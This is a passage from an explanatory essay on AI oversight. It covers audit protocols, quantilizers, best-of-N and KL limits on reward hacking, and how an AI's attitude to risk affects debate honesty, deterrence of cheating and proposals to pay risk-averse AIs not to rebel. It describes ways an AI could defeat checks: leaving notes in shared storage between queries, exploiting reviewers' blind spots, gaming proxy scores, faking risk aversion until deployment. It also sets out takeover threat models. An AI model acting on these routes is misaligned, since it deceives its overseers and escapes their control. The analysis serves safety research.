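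*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes that the oracle sign each answer cryptographically. The AI can then prove that all the answers are genuine, so the verifier needs neither a robust computation nor an honest opponent, though it has to trust the signer. The scheme saves the verifier's time, but people would still have to answer every question in the computation, because the AI can't substitute its own predictions for human judgments.

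Random checks also fail if the verifier doesn't recognise a bad item when it opens one. If the reviewer of the 20 translations notices a bad one only half the time, a single bad translation escapes with probability 75% rather than 50%. More checks can make up for this if the misses are random. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing companies that run language models for customers, gives an example in which the company cheats on 10% of requests and an audit recognises a dishonest answer only 1% of the time. The number of audits needed to catch the company with probability 95% is

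log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000,

whether it handles a million requests or a billion. A company that cheated on one request in a billion would almost certainly escape.

If reviewers consistently miss the same kinds of mistakes, more checks don't help, because an AI that knows which kinds they miss can make only those. This isn't cheating under the theorems' definition of the correct output, which is whatever follows from the oracle's answers. So if people reliably approve a harmful passage, the protocol will accurately confirm that they approve it.

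Guan and colleagues stress that their guarantee also fails if the AI can use storage that the verifier doesn't restore when it returns the AI to a saved state. An AI agent with access to a shared file or a website could leave notes about earlier questions and adjust its later answers to match. People could also carry information between questions. The theorem assumes an oracle whose answers never depend on earlier queries, which isn't true of a reviewer who remembers what the AI asked before.

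## Quantilizers: a worst case over unknown costs

A quantilizer limits how an AI picks its actions, whereas random checks catch bad work after the AI has produced it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for tasks where designers can't write down everything they care about. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI asked to reduce cancer rates. An AI that simply maximises its score might do this by giving people some other fatal illness. People almost never try anything like that, so a quantilizer chooses among actions a person might plausibly take, favouring those that score well.

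### The bound on expected cost

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as one drawn from human demonstrations. It ranks these actions by a proxy reward U, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, and samples from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the top 10%, in proportion to how often people take each action. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that have some probability under D.

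The probability that a quantilizer takes action a is

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 if it is below.

An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out, and let k be the average hidden cost when people choose. If no cost is negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is

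Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σₐ D(a) c(a)/q = k/q.

Suppose one human action in 10,000 is a disaster that costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so k = 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes the disaster at most 1% of the time, and its expected cost is at most 10. A maximiser would cause the disaster every time if that action had the highest score.

A 1% risk is large for a system that makes many choices. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 1% for people. The problem is worse if harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a disaster takes two steps, and people take each one 10% of the time, independently. People take both 1% of the time, but a system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 might take both every time, a 100-fold increase. If it instead samples from the top 10% of whole plans, the increase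 is at most 10-fold, but it can't be as selective about each step.

### The designer's maximin problem

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the problem that quantilizers solve. What the designers want from an action is U(a) + I(a), where I is an implicit reward covering everything the proxy omits. A hidden cost is a negative value of I. The designers don't know I, but they assume that it averages at least −k over the demonstrations, because a good teacher who forgets to mention a mistake will at least not make it often. They then look for the strategy S, a probability distribution over actions, that achieves

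max_S min_I E_S[U(a) + I(a)],

where the minimum runs over every I that meets this condition and E_S is the average when S picks the action. This is the maximin formula with an unknown function in place of an opponent. The designers are the ones who reason about the worst case.

If everything the proxy omits is a cost, the best strategy is a quantilizer. Any strategy S has an action whose probability it raises most compared with D, say by a factor of 1/q. In the worst case, the whole hidden cost falls on that action, so people would have an expected cost of k and S would have one of k/q. (If S takes an action that people never take, there is no limit to its cost, because the demonstrations give no information about that action.) Among strategies that raise no probability by more than a factor of 1/q, the one with the highest expected proxy reward moves as much probability as it can to the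 top of the ranking, which is what a q-quantilizer does.

The designers still have to choose q. Suppose proxy rewards in the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top fraction q then averages 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed result is 100 − 50q − k/q. For k = 0.1, this gives the following values.

| q | Average proxy reward | Worst expected cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
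| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.045 | 97.8 | 2.2 | 95.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 10 | 89.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 100 | −0.05 |

The best value is √(k/50), or about 0.045. Being more selective than this gains almost no proxy reward and adds a lot of risk. Designers may have only a rough idea of k, and *MONA* (2025), a paper about a different safeguard, lists the difficulty of judging what is "good enough" as quantilization's shortcoming.

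Ranking actions by a flawed score has some of the same effect as an opponent who places hidden costs where they will hurt most. Actions that the proxy overrates move up the ranking, so they are more common near the top than in the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an optimiser can exploit a scorer's weakness without understanding it, just by keeping whatever scores well. Harsanyi's objection to maximin, that it lets unlikely misfortunes decide everything, therefore applies less strongly here than the lack of a real opponent would suggest.

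Maximin is a reason to choose this design, but the k/q bound doesn't depend on it. The bound holds for any system that samples as specified. Such a system makes no strategic choice, so its attitude to risk and its beliefs about others don't affect the bound.

### When the proxy leaves out benefits

The optimality proof assumed that the proxy omits only costs. Carey proved that the best strategy changes if it can also omit large benefits.

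| What the proxy may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited costs but limited benefits | A quantilizer |
| Limited costs but unlimited benefits | Maximising the proxy, or imitation |
| Unlimited costs and unlimited benefits | Imitation only |

Suppose a gardener sprays a harmful pesticide on half of all days and cleans up the soil on the other half. Spraying has a hidden cost of 1,000 and cleaning has a hidden benefit of 1,000, so they cancel out on average and k = 0. If the proxy counts dead insects, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 sprays every day. It incurs a hidden cost of 1,000 a day, although the gardener's demonstrations looked harmless on average. If hidden benefits can be as large as b, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by b(1 − q)/q, which is 1,000 in this example, and if b has no limit, there is no guarantee.

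MIRI mentions the same weakness in its announcement: quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad consequences, which could be true of a lot of important work. A quantilizer seems best suited to narrow tasks in which people's usual behaviour is nearly harmless and isn't preventing some disaster that the proxy ignores.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, giving each system a proxy reward that differed from the true one. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction of recorded human games. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the recorded games and with systems trained to maximise the proxy.

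| Game | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

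The quantilizers beat the maximiser on the true reward in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper. The theory wouldn't suggest this, because the conditions for the guarantee hold only in the pinball game, where the proxy omits nothing but a penalty for trapping the ball.

Carey notes two sources of error that the theorems don't cover. The networks learned from a sample of human play, not from the full base distribution, and they only approximated the quantilizer they were supposed to copy. Small samples may explain part of the pattern, since the top 1% of the 3,835 Hopper recordings is about 38 games and the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four.

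### Best-of-N sampling

Many developers already use something close to a quantilizer, although *Quantilization*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, calls quantilizers more a theoretical tool than a practical design. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The score is the proxy reward, and the language model supplies the base distribution.

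Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's probability in a single draw. Best-of-N therefore has the same kind of bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. With N = 100, it causes the one-in-10,000 disaster at most 1% of the time. It scores slightly lower than the quantilizer with the same bound, since the best of 100 draws outscores 99.0% of the base distribution on average, compared with 99.5% for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

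The bound weakens as N grows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N eventually exploits the reward model's errors, so that extra samples make the answers worse. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this with a small Llama model. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

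In March 2026, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derived a remedy that has the form of a quantilizer. They look for the policy π that has the highest expected proxy reward after subtracting a penalty,

R · Σₐ D(a) max(π(a)/D(a) − M, 0),

where R is the largest possible reward. The penalty is zero as long as no answer becomes more than M times as likely as in the reference model D. Beyond that, each extra unit of probability costs R, which is at least as much as it could earn. The best policy samples from the reference model but keeps only answers above a reward threshold, which it sets so that a fraction 1/M of answers pass. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

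A quantilizer is also easy to run. The system draws N answers and returns one at random from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, it picks one of the ten best. Each time the disastrous answer is drawn, it has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the overall risk is at most 1%. Ordinary best-of-1,000 sampling could cause the disaster 9.5% of the time. Sriraman and Block prove that their rule's performance doesn't get worse as N grows if M stays fixed.

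They measure performance by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer has a higher true reward than a fresh one from the reference model. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal, and they expect it to stay popular. But win rate counts a disaster as a single loss, the same as an answer only slightly worse than average. The older k/q bound, which also applies to their rule, is more informative about catastrophic risks.

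Huang and colleagues had already proposed a rule that also avoids this decline. It limits the average of a policy's probability ratio π(a)/D(a), whereas a quantilizer limits the maximum. They proved that this rule is optimal for expected reward when the reward model has a small mean squared error, but Sriraman and Block show that it can do far worse on win rate.

### KL penalties

The usual way to keep a language model near its starting point during training is a penalty on KL divergence. For a policy π and base distribution D, this is

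KL(π ‖ D) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/D(a)).

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the quantilizer's bound limits the ratio for every action and therefore also limits KL. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL of at most ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-N, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) studies the upper bound ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for N = 100.

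The reverse doesn't hold. A policy with a KL divergence of 4.6 can raise the probability of the one-in-10,000 disaster to about 57% if it uses all of that divergence to make that one action more likely. Its expected cost is then about 570, compared with at most 10 for the quantilizer.

Even a tiny KL can be dangerous if the costs are extreme. Suppose people take an action that costs a million once in a trillion choices. A policy that takes it once in 10,000 choices and otherwise imitates people has a KL of only about 0.002 but an expected cost of 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it at most once in ten billion choices. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If a quantity is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can make its average as large as you like while keeping KL as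 close to zero as you like. If the quantity is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits its average.

Whether a KL penalty gives a useful guarantee depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are too. They warn that future reward signals may differ.

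Some of their results also weaken the case for quantilizers. They consider a system that picks at random among all actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of true value, then as the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the chosen actions falls back to that of the base distribution. A very selective quantilizer could therefore be no more useful than imitation, even though its cost bound still holds.

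### Designers who know something about the costs

Designers who have information about the hidden costs can do better than the worst-case rule. In the example where proxy rewards run from 0 to 100, suppose the designers have good reason to think that hidden costs are unrelated to the proxy reward. The top-scoring action then has an expected cost of 0.1, so maximising the proxy gives an expected result of 99.9, compared with about 97.7 for the quantilizer that maximin recommends. If the designers are wrong, though, maximising the proxy gives them no protection against high hidden costs.

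Designers can act on some other beliefs while giving up less proxy reward. Suppose they suspect that the disaster is the highest-scoring action. They can discard the top 0.01% of the base distribution and sample from the next 1%. This gives up about 0.01 points of proxy reward, and if they are right, it avoids the disaster. If they are wrong, they still have the original bound, because sampling from *any* slice that holds 1% of the base distribution raises probabilities at most 100-fold. The LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* includes the observation that cutting off the top can be optimal when the proxy's accuracy declines quickly enough.

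Yu and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues' rule as too conservative, because it penalises all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They instead estimate where the reward model is unreliable, by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so the method lowers the answer's score. At N = 512, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the school mathematics problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder reasoning tasks. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer whose features the network predicted best raised accuracy on the harder tasks to 22.1%.

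These are large improvements, but the method has no equivalent of the k/q bound. Its supporting theorem covers a simplified case with linear rewards, and the AI could still exploit an error that the small network doesn't flag. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy for the worst case among only those reward functions that are sufficiently correlated with the true one.

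### When the base distribution is a trained imitation

Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, so a real quantilizer would sample from a model trained to imitate people. Ordinary software can sample and rank the actions exactly as specified, but the bound is then relative to the model's distribution rather than people's. If the disaster has a probability of one in 1,000 under the model but one in 10,000 under people's actual behavior, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can cause it 10% of the time.

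Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how bad this can get when designers use KL to keep an agent close to an imitator. An imitator can be close to the people it imitates and still, very rarely, take an action they never take. An agent that behaves just like this imitator has zero KL to the imitator but infinite KL to the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

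The problem is greatest in new situations. A good imitator that has never seen people in a situation can't be sure what they would do, so it has to give some probability to many actions they would refuse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after any event unprecedented in the agent's history, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while keeping its KL divergence from an idealised imitator below a certain bound. This bound is low when short programs can describe the event and the reward. If the agent can earn that much only by seizing control of the reward, the KL penalty may not prevent it from doing so. More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

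A quantilizer has the same problem because it multiplies whatever probability the imitator gives to such a policy. To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. Their proposal has good theoretical properties, but the ideal version cannot be computed, and they had no practical approximation to test.

### Harmful plans that score well

The base distribution may also be unsafe. If 1% of its plans are harmful and all of them score in the top 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses a harmful plan every time. The bound still holds, but k is too large for it to be useful. Wahi makes the related point that a small change in behaviour can exploit an error on outputs that were already common. In one commercial system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge rated highly, but the system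 became no more precise at identifying defects.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on the same forum, considers asking a language model to write as a good and very capable person, then picking the best of many plans. As the selection gets stricter, the winning plan is more likely to come from an unusual source, such as the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model because it increases danger along with capability. It also requires many samples. Choosing the best plan in a thousand takes about a thousand samples and provides only about ten bits of selection (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A commenter argues that the fairer comparison is with systems that don't start from a generative model at all, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger worry than the selection.

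A system designed to reach only a good enough result might do so by building a maximiser. In its announcement, MIRI hoped that quantilizers would at least avoid this problem, since they would rarely hand over to a maximiser if doing so was very unusual under the base distribution. Whether it is unusual depends on whose actions the distribution describes. Programmers train and launch optimising systems all the time, so it may not be unusual for a model that imitates them.

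The bound gives even less protection if the model that supplies the plans has aims of its own. The model could propose harmful plans as often as it liked and write them to score well. A larger q would reduce the selection for such plans, but even at q = 1 the designers would get whatever the model chose to propose.

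## What breaks when the AI likes risk

Debaters, cake-cutters and AIs facing random checks choose their own strategies, unlike a quantilizer. If they like risk, they may pass up the safe option that maximin recommends. The damage depends on how the designers reward results.

### When only winning counts

Suppose a debate can end only in a win or a loss, and a debater cares about nothing else. If a strategy wins with probability P, its expected utility is

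P u(win) + (1 − P) u(loss) = u(loss) + P [u(win) − u(loss)].

The term in square brackets is positive for any debater that prefers winning, so all of them rank strategies by P.

In the example of the honest and the lying debater, a reckless debater and a timid one therefore both start lying once they think a lie is more likely to be missed than caught. Only a maximin debater stays honest past that point. So in a win-or-lose debate, liking risk adds no harm beyond what already comes from acting on beliefs about whether a lie will be caught.

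That result depends on considering one debate at a time. An AI that cares how many of ten debates it wins faces eleven possible outcomes, from zero wins to ten, so its attitude to risk matters.

### Graded scores

Some schemes give partial rewards. Kenton and colleagues, for example, rewarded Alice with the fraction of the judge's votes that she won. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 points for sure, while a dishonest one earns 1 or 0 with equal chances. Honesty earns more on average. But a debater whose utility is the square of its points gets 0.6² = 0.36 from honesty and (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5 from the gamble, so it gambles. It would prefer honesty only if honesty earned more than √0.5, or about 0.71 points.

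A taste for risk also changes the game between the debaters. Suppose their points always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum in points. The table shows each debater's expected utility if both have the same attitude to risk.

| How they share the point | Both like risk (utility x²) | Both dislike risk (utility √x) |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Coin toss for the whole point | 0.50 | 0.50 |

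Two risk-seeking debaters would both prefer a gamble to a certain score with the same average. Each can act on this preference without the other's agreement, because it gains from anything that makes the result more random without lowering its own average, such as confusing the judge. Two risk-averse debaters would both prefer the certain score, and might both hold back criticisms that could swing the verdict either way. In both cases the game is zero-sum in points but not in utility, so von Neumann's theorem no longer applies to the game the debaters are actually playing.

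Protocols are especially vulnerable to a risk-seeking AI when honesty has only a slightly higher average payoff than lying. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice might average only 1/256 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a liar averages about zero. Suppose Alice's payoff for honesty is always exactly 1/256, and her utility is (1 + V)², where V is her payoff. She will then prefer a lie that gains or loses 0.09 with equal probability. The theorem doesn't rule out such a lie because it limits only a liar's average payoff, not how much the payoff varies.

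A risk-seeking cake-cutter also cuts less evenly. It could divide the 100-gram cake into pieces of 89.8 and 10.2 grams and hope that the chooser takes the smaller one. A risk-neutral cutter does this if it thinks the chance of losing the large piece is below 50%. A cutter whose utility is the square of its piece's weight does it if it thinks that chance is below about 70%.

### The deterrence condition

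An AI that likes risk is also harder to deter from cheating in a cut-and-choose check. Suppose cheating gains it G if nobody notices and costs it L if the verifier catches it, which happens with probability d. Honesty gains and costs nothing. On average, cheating pays

(1 − d)G − dL,

which is negative when d > G/(G + L). If G = 10 and L = 5, a risk-neutral AI refrains when the chance of detection is above 10/15, or 2/3. A check that catches half of all cheating leaves it an average profit of 2.5.

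More generally, an AI that starts with w and has utility function u refrains when

d > [u(w + G) − u(w)] / [u(w + G) − u(w − L)].

An AI that starts with 5 ends with 15 if it cheats successfully, 5 if it is honest, and 0 if the verifier catches it cheating.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse (utility √x) | Above 42% |
| Risk-neutral (utility x) | Above 67% |
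| Risk-seeking (utility x²) | Above 89% |
| Maximin, assuming the worst about chance | Anything above 0 |

Designers can deter cheating by checking more often or by punishing it more harshly, and which works better depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose an AI has 10 and could gain another 10 by cheating. One verifier catches half of all cheating and leaves a caught AI with nothing. Another catches ten cheats in eleven but leaves a caught AI with 9. Cheating leaves the AI with 10 on average under either verifier, the same as honesty, so a risk-neutral AI is indifferent. For a risk-seeking AI with utility x², honesty is worth 100, while cheating is worth 200 under the harsh verifier and 110 under the frequent one. More frequent checks therefore remove most of the temptation for this AI, whereas a risk-averse AI is deterred more by the rarer, harsher penalty.

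### Paying in lottery tickets

Designers can often get round the AI's attitude to risk by paying it in lottery tickets for one fixed prize. A score of x, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the AI a probability x of winning. If a strategy's average score is m, the AI wins with overall probability m, and its expected utility is

u(nothing) + m [u(prize) − u(nothing)].

This is the win-or-lose formula again, so every expected-utility maximiser that wants the prize tries to collect as many tickets as it can on average. In the earlier example, honesty now gives a 60% chance of the prize and the dishonest gamble gives 50%, so even the risk-seeking debater is honest. Two debaters who share a fixed stock of tickets for one prize again play a constant-sum game, and the deterrence threshold returns to G/(G + L), with gains and losses measured in tickets. The designers need to hold a single draw at the end,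 because if every debate has its own draw and prize, the AI can win several prizes and its attitude to risk matters again.

The method can fail if the AI doesn't maximise expected utility. An AI that assumes the worst about chance expects to lose any draw it isn't certain to win, so it has no reason to prefer holding 60 of the 100 tickets to holding one. Using lottery tickets would therefore remove a reason for the most cautious kind of AI to be honest. An AI that uses the Hurwicz criterion, which averages the best and worst results, also values 60 tickets and one ticket equally.

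Rank-dependent utility is a less extreme case. It lets a chooser give extra weight to good or bad results according to how they rank. Suppose an optimistic AI replaces a probability p of doing better with √p. It can take 52 tickets out of 100, or an even chance of 80 or 20. If it first works out its overall chance of winning, it takes the 52 tickets, because the gamble gives it only 50%. But if it evaluates the gamble over tickets and the final draw separately, it gets √0.52, or about 0.72, from the sure tickets and

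√0.5 × √0.8 + (1 − √0.5) × √0.2 ≈ 0.76

from the gamble, so it gambles.

### Measured attitudes of language models

Current language models show little preference for risk, but they are also far from playing maximin. In one test in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), models chose between a sure payoff of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. A maximin chooser would take even the sure 5. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure payoff at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral because the sure payoffs are whole tokens. In a similar test of nine models, where the tokens had no consequences, the switching points ranged from 7.8 (Kimi K3 choosing for a person) to 10.4 (Llama 4 Maverick choosing for itself).

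Rewording the question made almost no difference to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was less stable. Its switching point varied by about 0.9 tokens even when Mikaelson and colleagues kept only the most consistent 80% of rewordings.

An AI's attitude to risk can change with the stakes even if it stays the same across different wordings. When the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to 24%. A developer who measures an AI's attitude on small bets could therefore misjudge it on large ones.

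Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff and act on it. Older models usually calculated it too, but more often chose differently because of the story around the numbers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar split among 20 models. Reasoning models came close to maximising expected payoff. The order of the options, and whether they were described as gains or losses, hardly affected these models but strongly affected conversational ones. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference.

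Calculation only partly explains how models treat risk. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that all seven models tested shifted their advice depending on whether the same odds were described as gains or losses, and that conversational paraphrases did not change the average shift. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Five of them ranked in nearly the same order of caution in all three, but Grok 4 was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. Safety training may account for some of the caution. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 models, found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more risk-averse.

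A cautious choice doesn't always come from an attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models how many decisions in every 100 they would make without human review, offering either a fixed number or a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took a fixed 14, explaining in writing that oversight catches its errors and that it didn't value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a fixed 34 because the gamble averages 45. The explanations may not reflect what drove the choices, but an AI that values oversight would choose the 14 however much it liked gambling with money. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer this question 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% of the time when the fixed option was, so its attitude is hard to determine.

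These choices were hypothetical, and the gambles in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests all had even odds. We can infer little from them about how a model would treat a small chance of an enormous gain.

### Training AIs to be risk-averse

An AI that is considering rebellion faces a gamble with an enormous prize. In June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed training AIs to turn down such gambles by making them risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power (*Risk-Averse AIs*, Forethought, 2026). A risk-averse AI would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble pays $50 on average.

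The argument starts from the loss L in the deterrence condition. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend may expect them to modify it or shut it down anyway, so it has little to lose by rebelling. If people pay it for cooperating, it has something to lose. But a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment. Forethought recommends aiming for the utility function

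u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α, which is 0.01 in the main example, measures its risk aversion. Utility never rises above 1, so however large the prize for rebellion is, it can't make up for a low enough chance of success.

Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability s and leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks that people would honour a promised payment of x with probability p. It cooperates if p(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than s, which means that

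x > (1/α) ln(p/(p − s)).

With s at 50%, the payment depends on how far the AI trusts the promise.

| Chance that people pay as promised | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | $393 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 90% | $81 |

Even the largest of these comes to only about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. But if the AI thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as payment, no sum is enough. The proposal is therefore only for AIs whose rebellion would still have a real chance of failing.

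More risk aversion isn't always better. When the AI's risk aversion, α, is 0.01, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to it. At α = 0.1 the gamble is worth about $7, and as α grows without limit, the gamble's value falls toward $0, its worst result, as in maximin. An AI that was much too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, while an AI with α = 0.01 would cooperate.

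Risk aversion in resources doesn't have to disrupt a debate either. A risk-averse AI of this kind still maximises expected utility, so rewarding it with lottery tickets would make it risk-neutral about its score. Forethought compares such incentives to the bonuses of hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but have to take risks with the fund's.

The proposed training includes describing AIs as risk-averse in the documents that specify their character, and rewarding risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions. A more ambitious method offers AIs real choices, such as $4 for sure or an even chance of $10, and lets them spend the money. Another method pays an AI during ordinary training, with payments that rise faster than its reward. For example, a reward of 0.5 might earn $60 and a reward of 1 might earn $230. Training treats a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0 as equally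 good, so the AI learns to value $60 for sure and an even chance of $230 equally. This teaches nothing about risk in tasks where the reward can take only two values, for the same reason that risk attitude doesn't matter in a win-or-lose debate. For those tasks, Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the AI bet on its own success.

They are cautiously optimistic that the training could work. It is easy to check whether an AI chose the right gamble, but it can be hard to check whether it followed complicated instructions well. Many degrees of risk aversion would be good enough, and an AI might learn it early, before it is able to deceive its trainers. But they accept that an AI that already wanted vast resources and understood its situation could fake risk aversion until people deployed it.

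Developers also have to train on small stakes and hope that the risk aversion carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, the model chose the cooperative option in 2% of questions with astronomical stakes. The best methods of training on small gambles raised that to about 70%, which Zhang and colleagues consider too low for a reliable failsafe.

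Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if such a description were always in their instructions. The two Gemma models took on the character readily, but the two Qwen models did so much less. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on the original format. For Gemma, training on the original format worked as well as character training or better. Character training also made the larger Gemma model too cautious on close calls and strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

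The same techniques can also push models toward seeking risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning that fitted models to several chosen utility functions, including a risk-seeking one.

### Greenblatt's case for risk-seeking AIs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley and MacAskill that it might be better for AIs to seek risk. A risk-seeking AI might try to take over while it was still likely to fail, and a failed attempt would be striking evidence that something was wrong. A risk-averse AI might do nothing, or accept payments, until it was strong enough to win.

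Suppose people offer a misaligned AI a tenth of the world's resources to cooperate. If a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, a risk-neutral AI rebels when its chance of success is above 10%. If its utility from a share x of the resources is x², it rebels above 1%, and if its utility is √x, only above about 32%. The risk-seeking AI will therefore attempt takeovers with the lowest chance of success, and a failed attempt reveals that it is misaligned. But this helps only if people respond to the failure. If they treated each attempt as a glitch and carried on, fifty attempts with a 1% chance each would have about a 40% chance of at least one success.

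Thornley answered, roughly, that an attempt convincing enough to persuade governments would probably have to get far, which would make it more likely to succeed. Even then, people might dismiss it as one company's mistake. Thornley thought risk-averse AIs could provide evidence more safely. Anyone with access to one could give it money, promise that it would face no consequences, and instruct it to donate the money to a particular charity. A misaligned AI would spend the money on its own aims, and other people could repeat the experiment. Developers could also pay risk-averse AIs for safety research.

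Greenblatt thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a deal in a laboratory, and worried that training might produce schemers too cautious to accept any deal. Greenblatt still guessed that risk-averse AIs would be preferable overall to risk-neutral ones, perhaps with some risk-neutral ones for experiments. Greenblatt's larger doubt was whether risk aversion learned in training would survive in an AI that turned out badly misaligned, and Thornley agreed that nobody could be confident it would.

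## What breaks when the AI acts on beliefs about others

In a win-or-lose debate, an AI's beliefs about its opponent affect how it plays, but its attitude to risk doesn't. An AI that maximises its chance of winning will lie once it is confident enough that the opponent will miss the lie. How confident it has to be depends on the probabilities in the guarantee.

### The belief threshold

Suppose honesty wins with probability c whatever the opponent does. A lie wins for certain if the opponent misses it, and with probability s if the opponent finds it. An AI that gives a miss probability m expects a lie to win with probability m + (1 − m)s. This exceeds c when

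m > (c − s)/(1 − s).

The formula is easier to understand in terms of losses. An honest AI loses with probability 1 − c. A lying AI loses only if the opponent finds the lie and the judge then rules against the liar, which happens with probability (1 − m)(1 − s). The AI picks whichever strategy loses less often.

| Honesty wins (c) | A lie wins when found (s) | Lying pays if a miss is more likely than |
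|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 0.01 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 1/3 | 98.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% |

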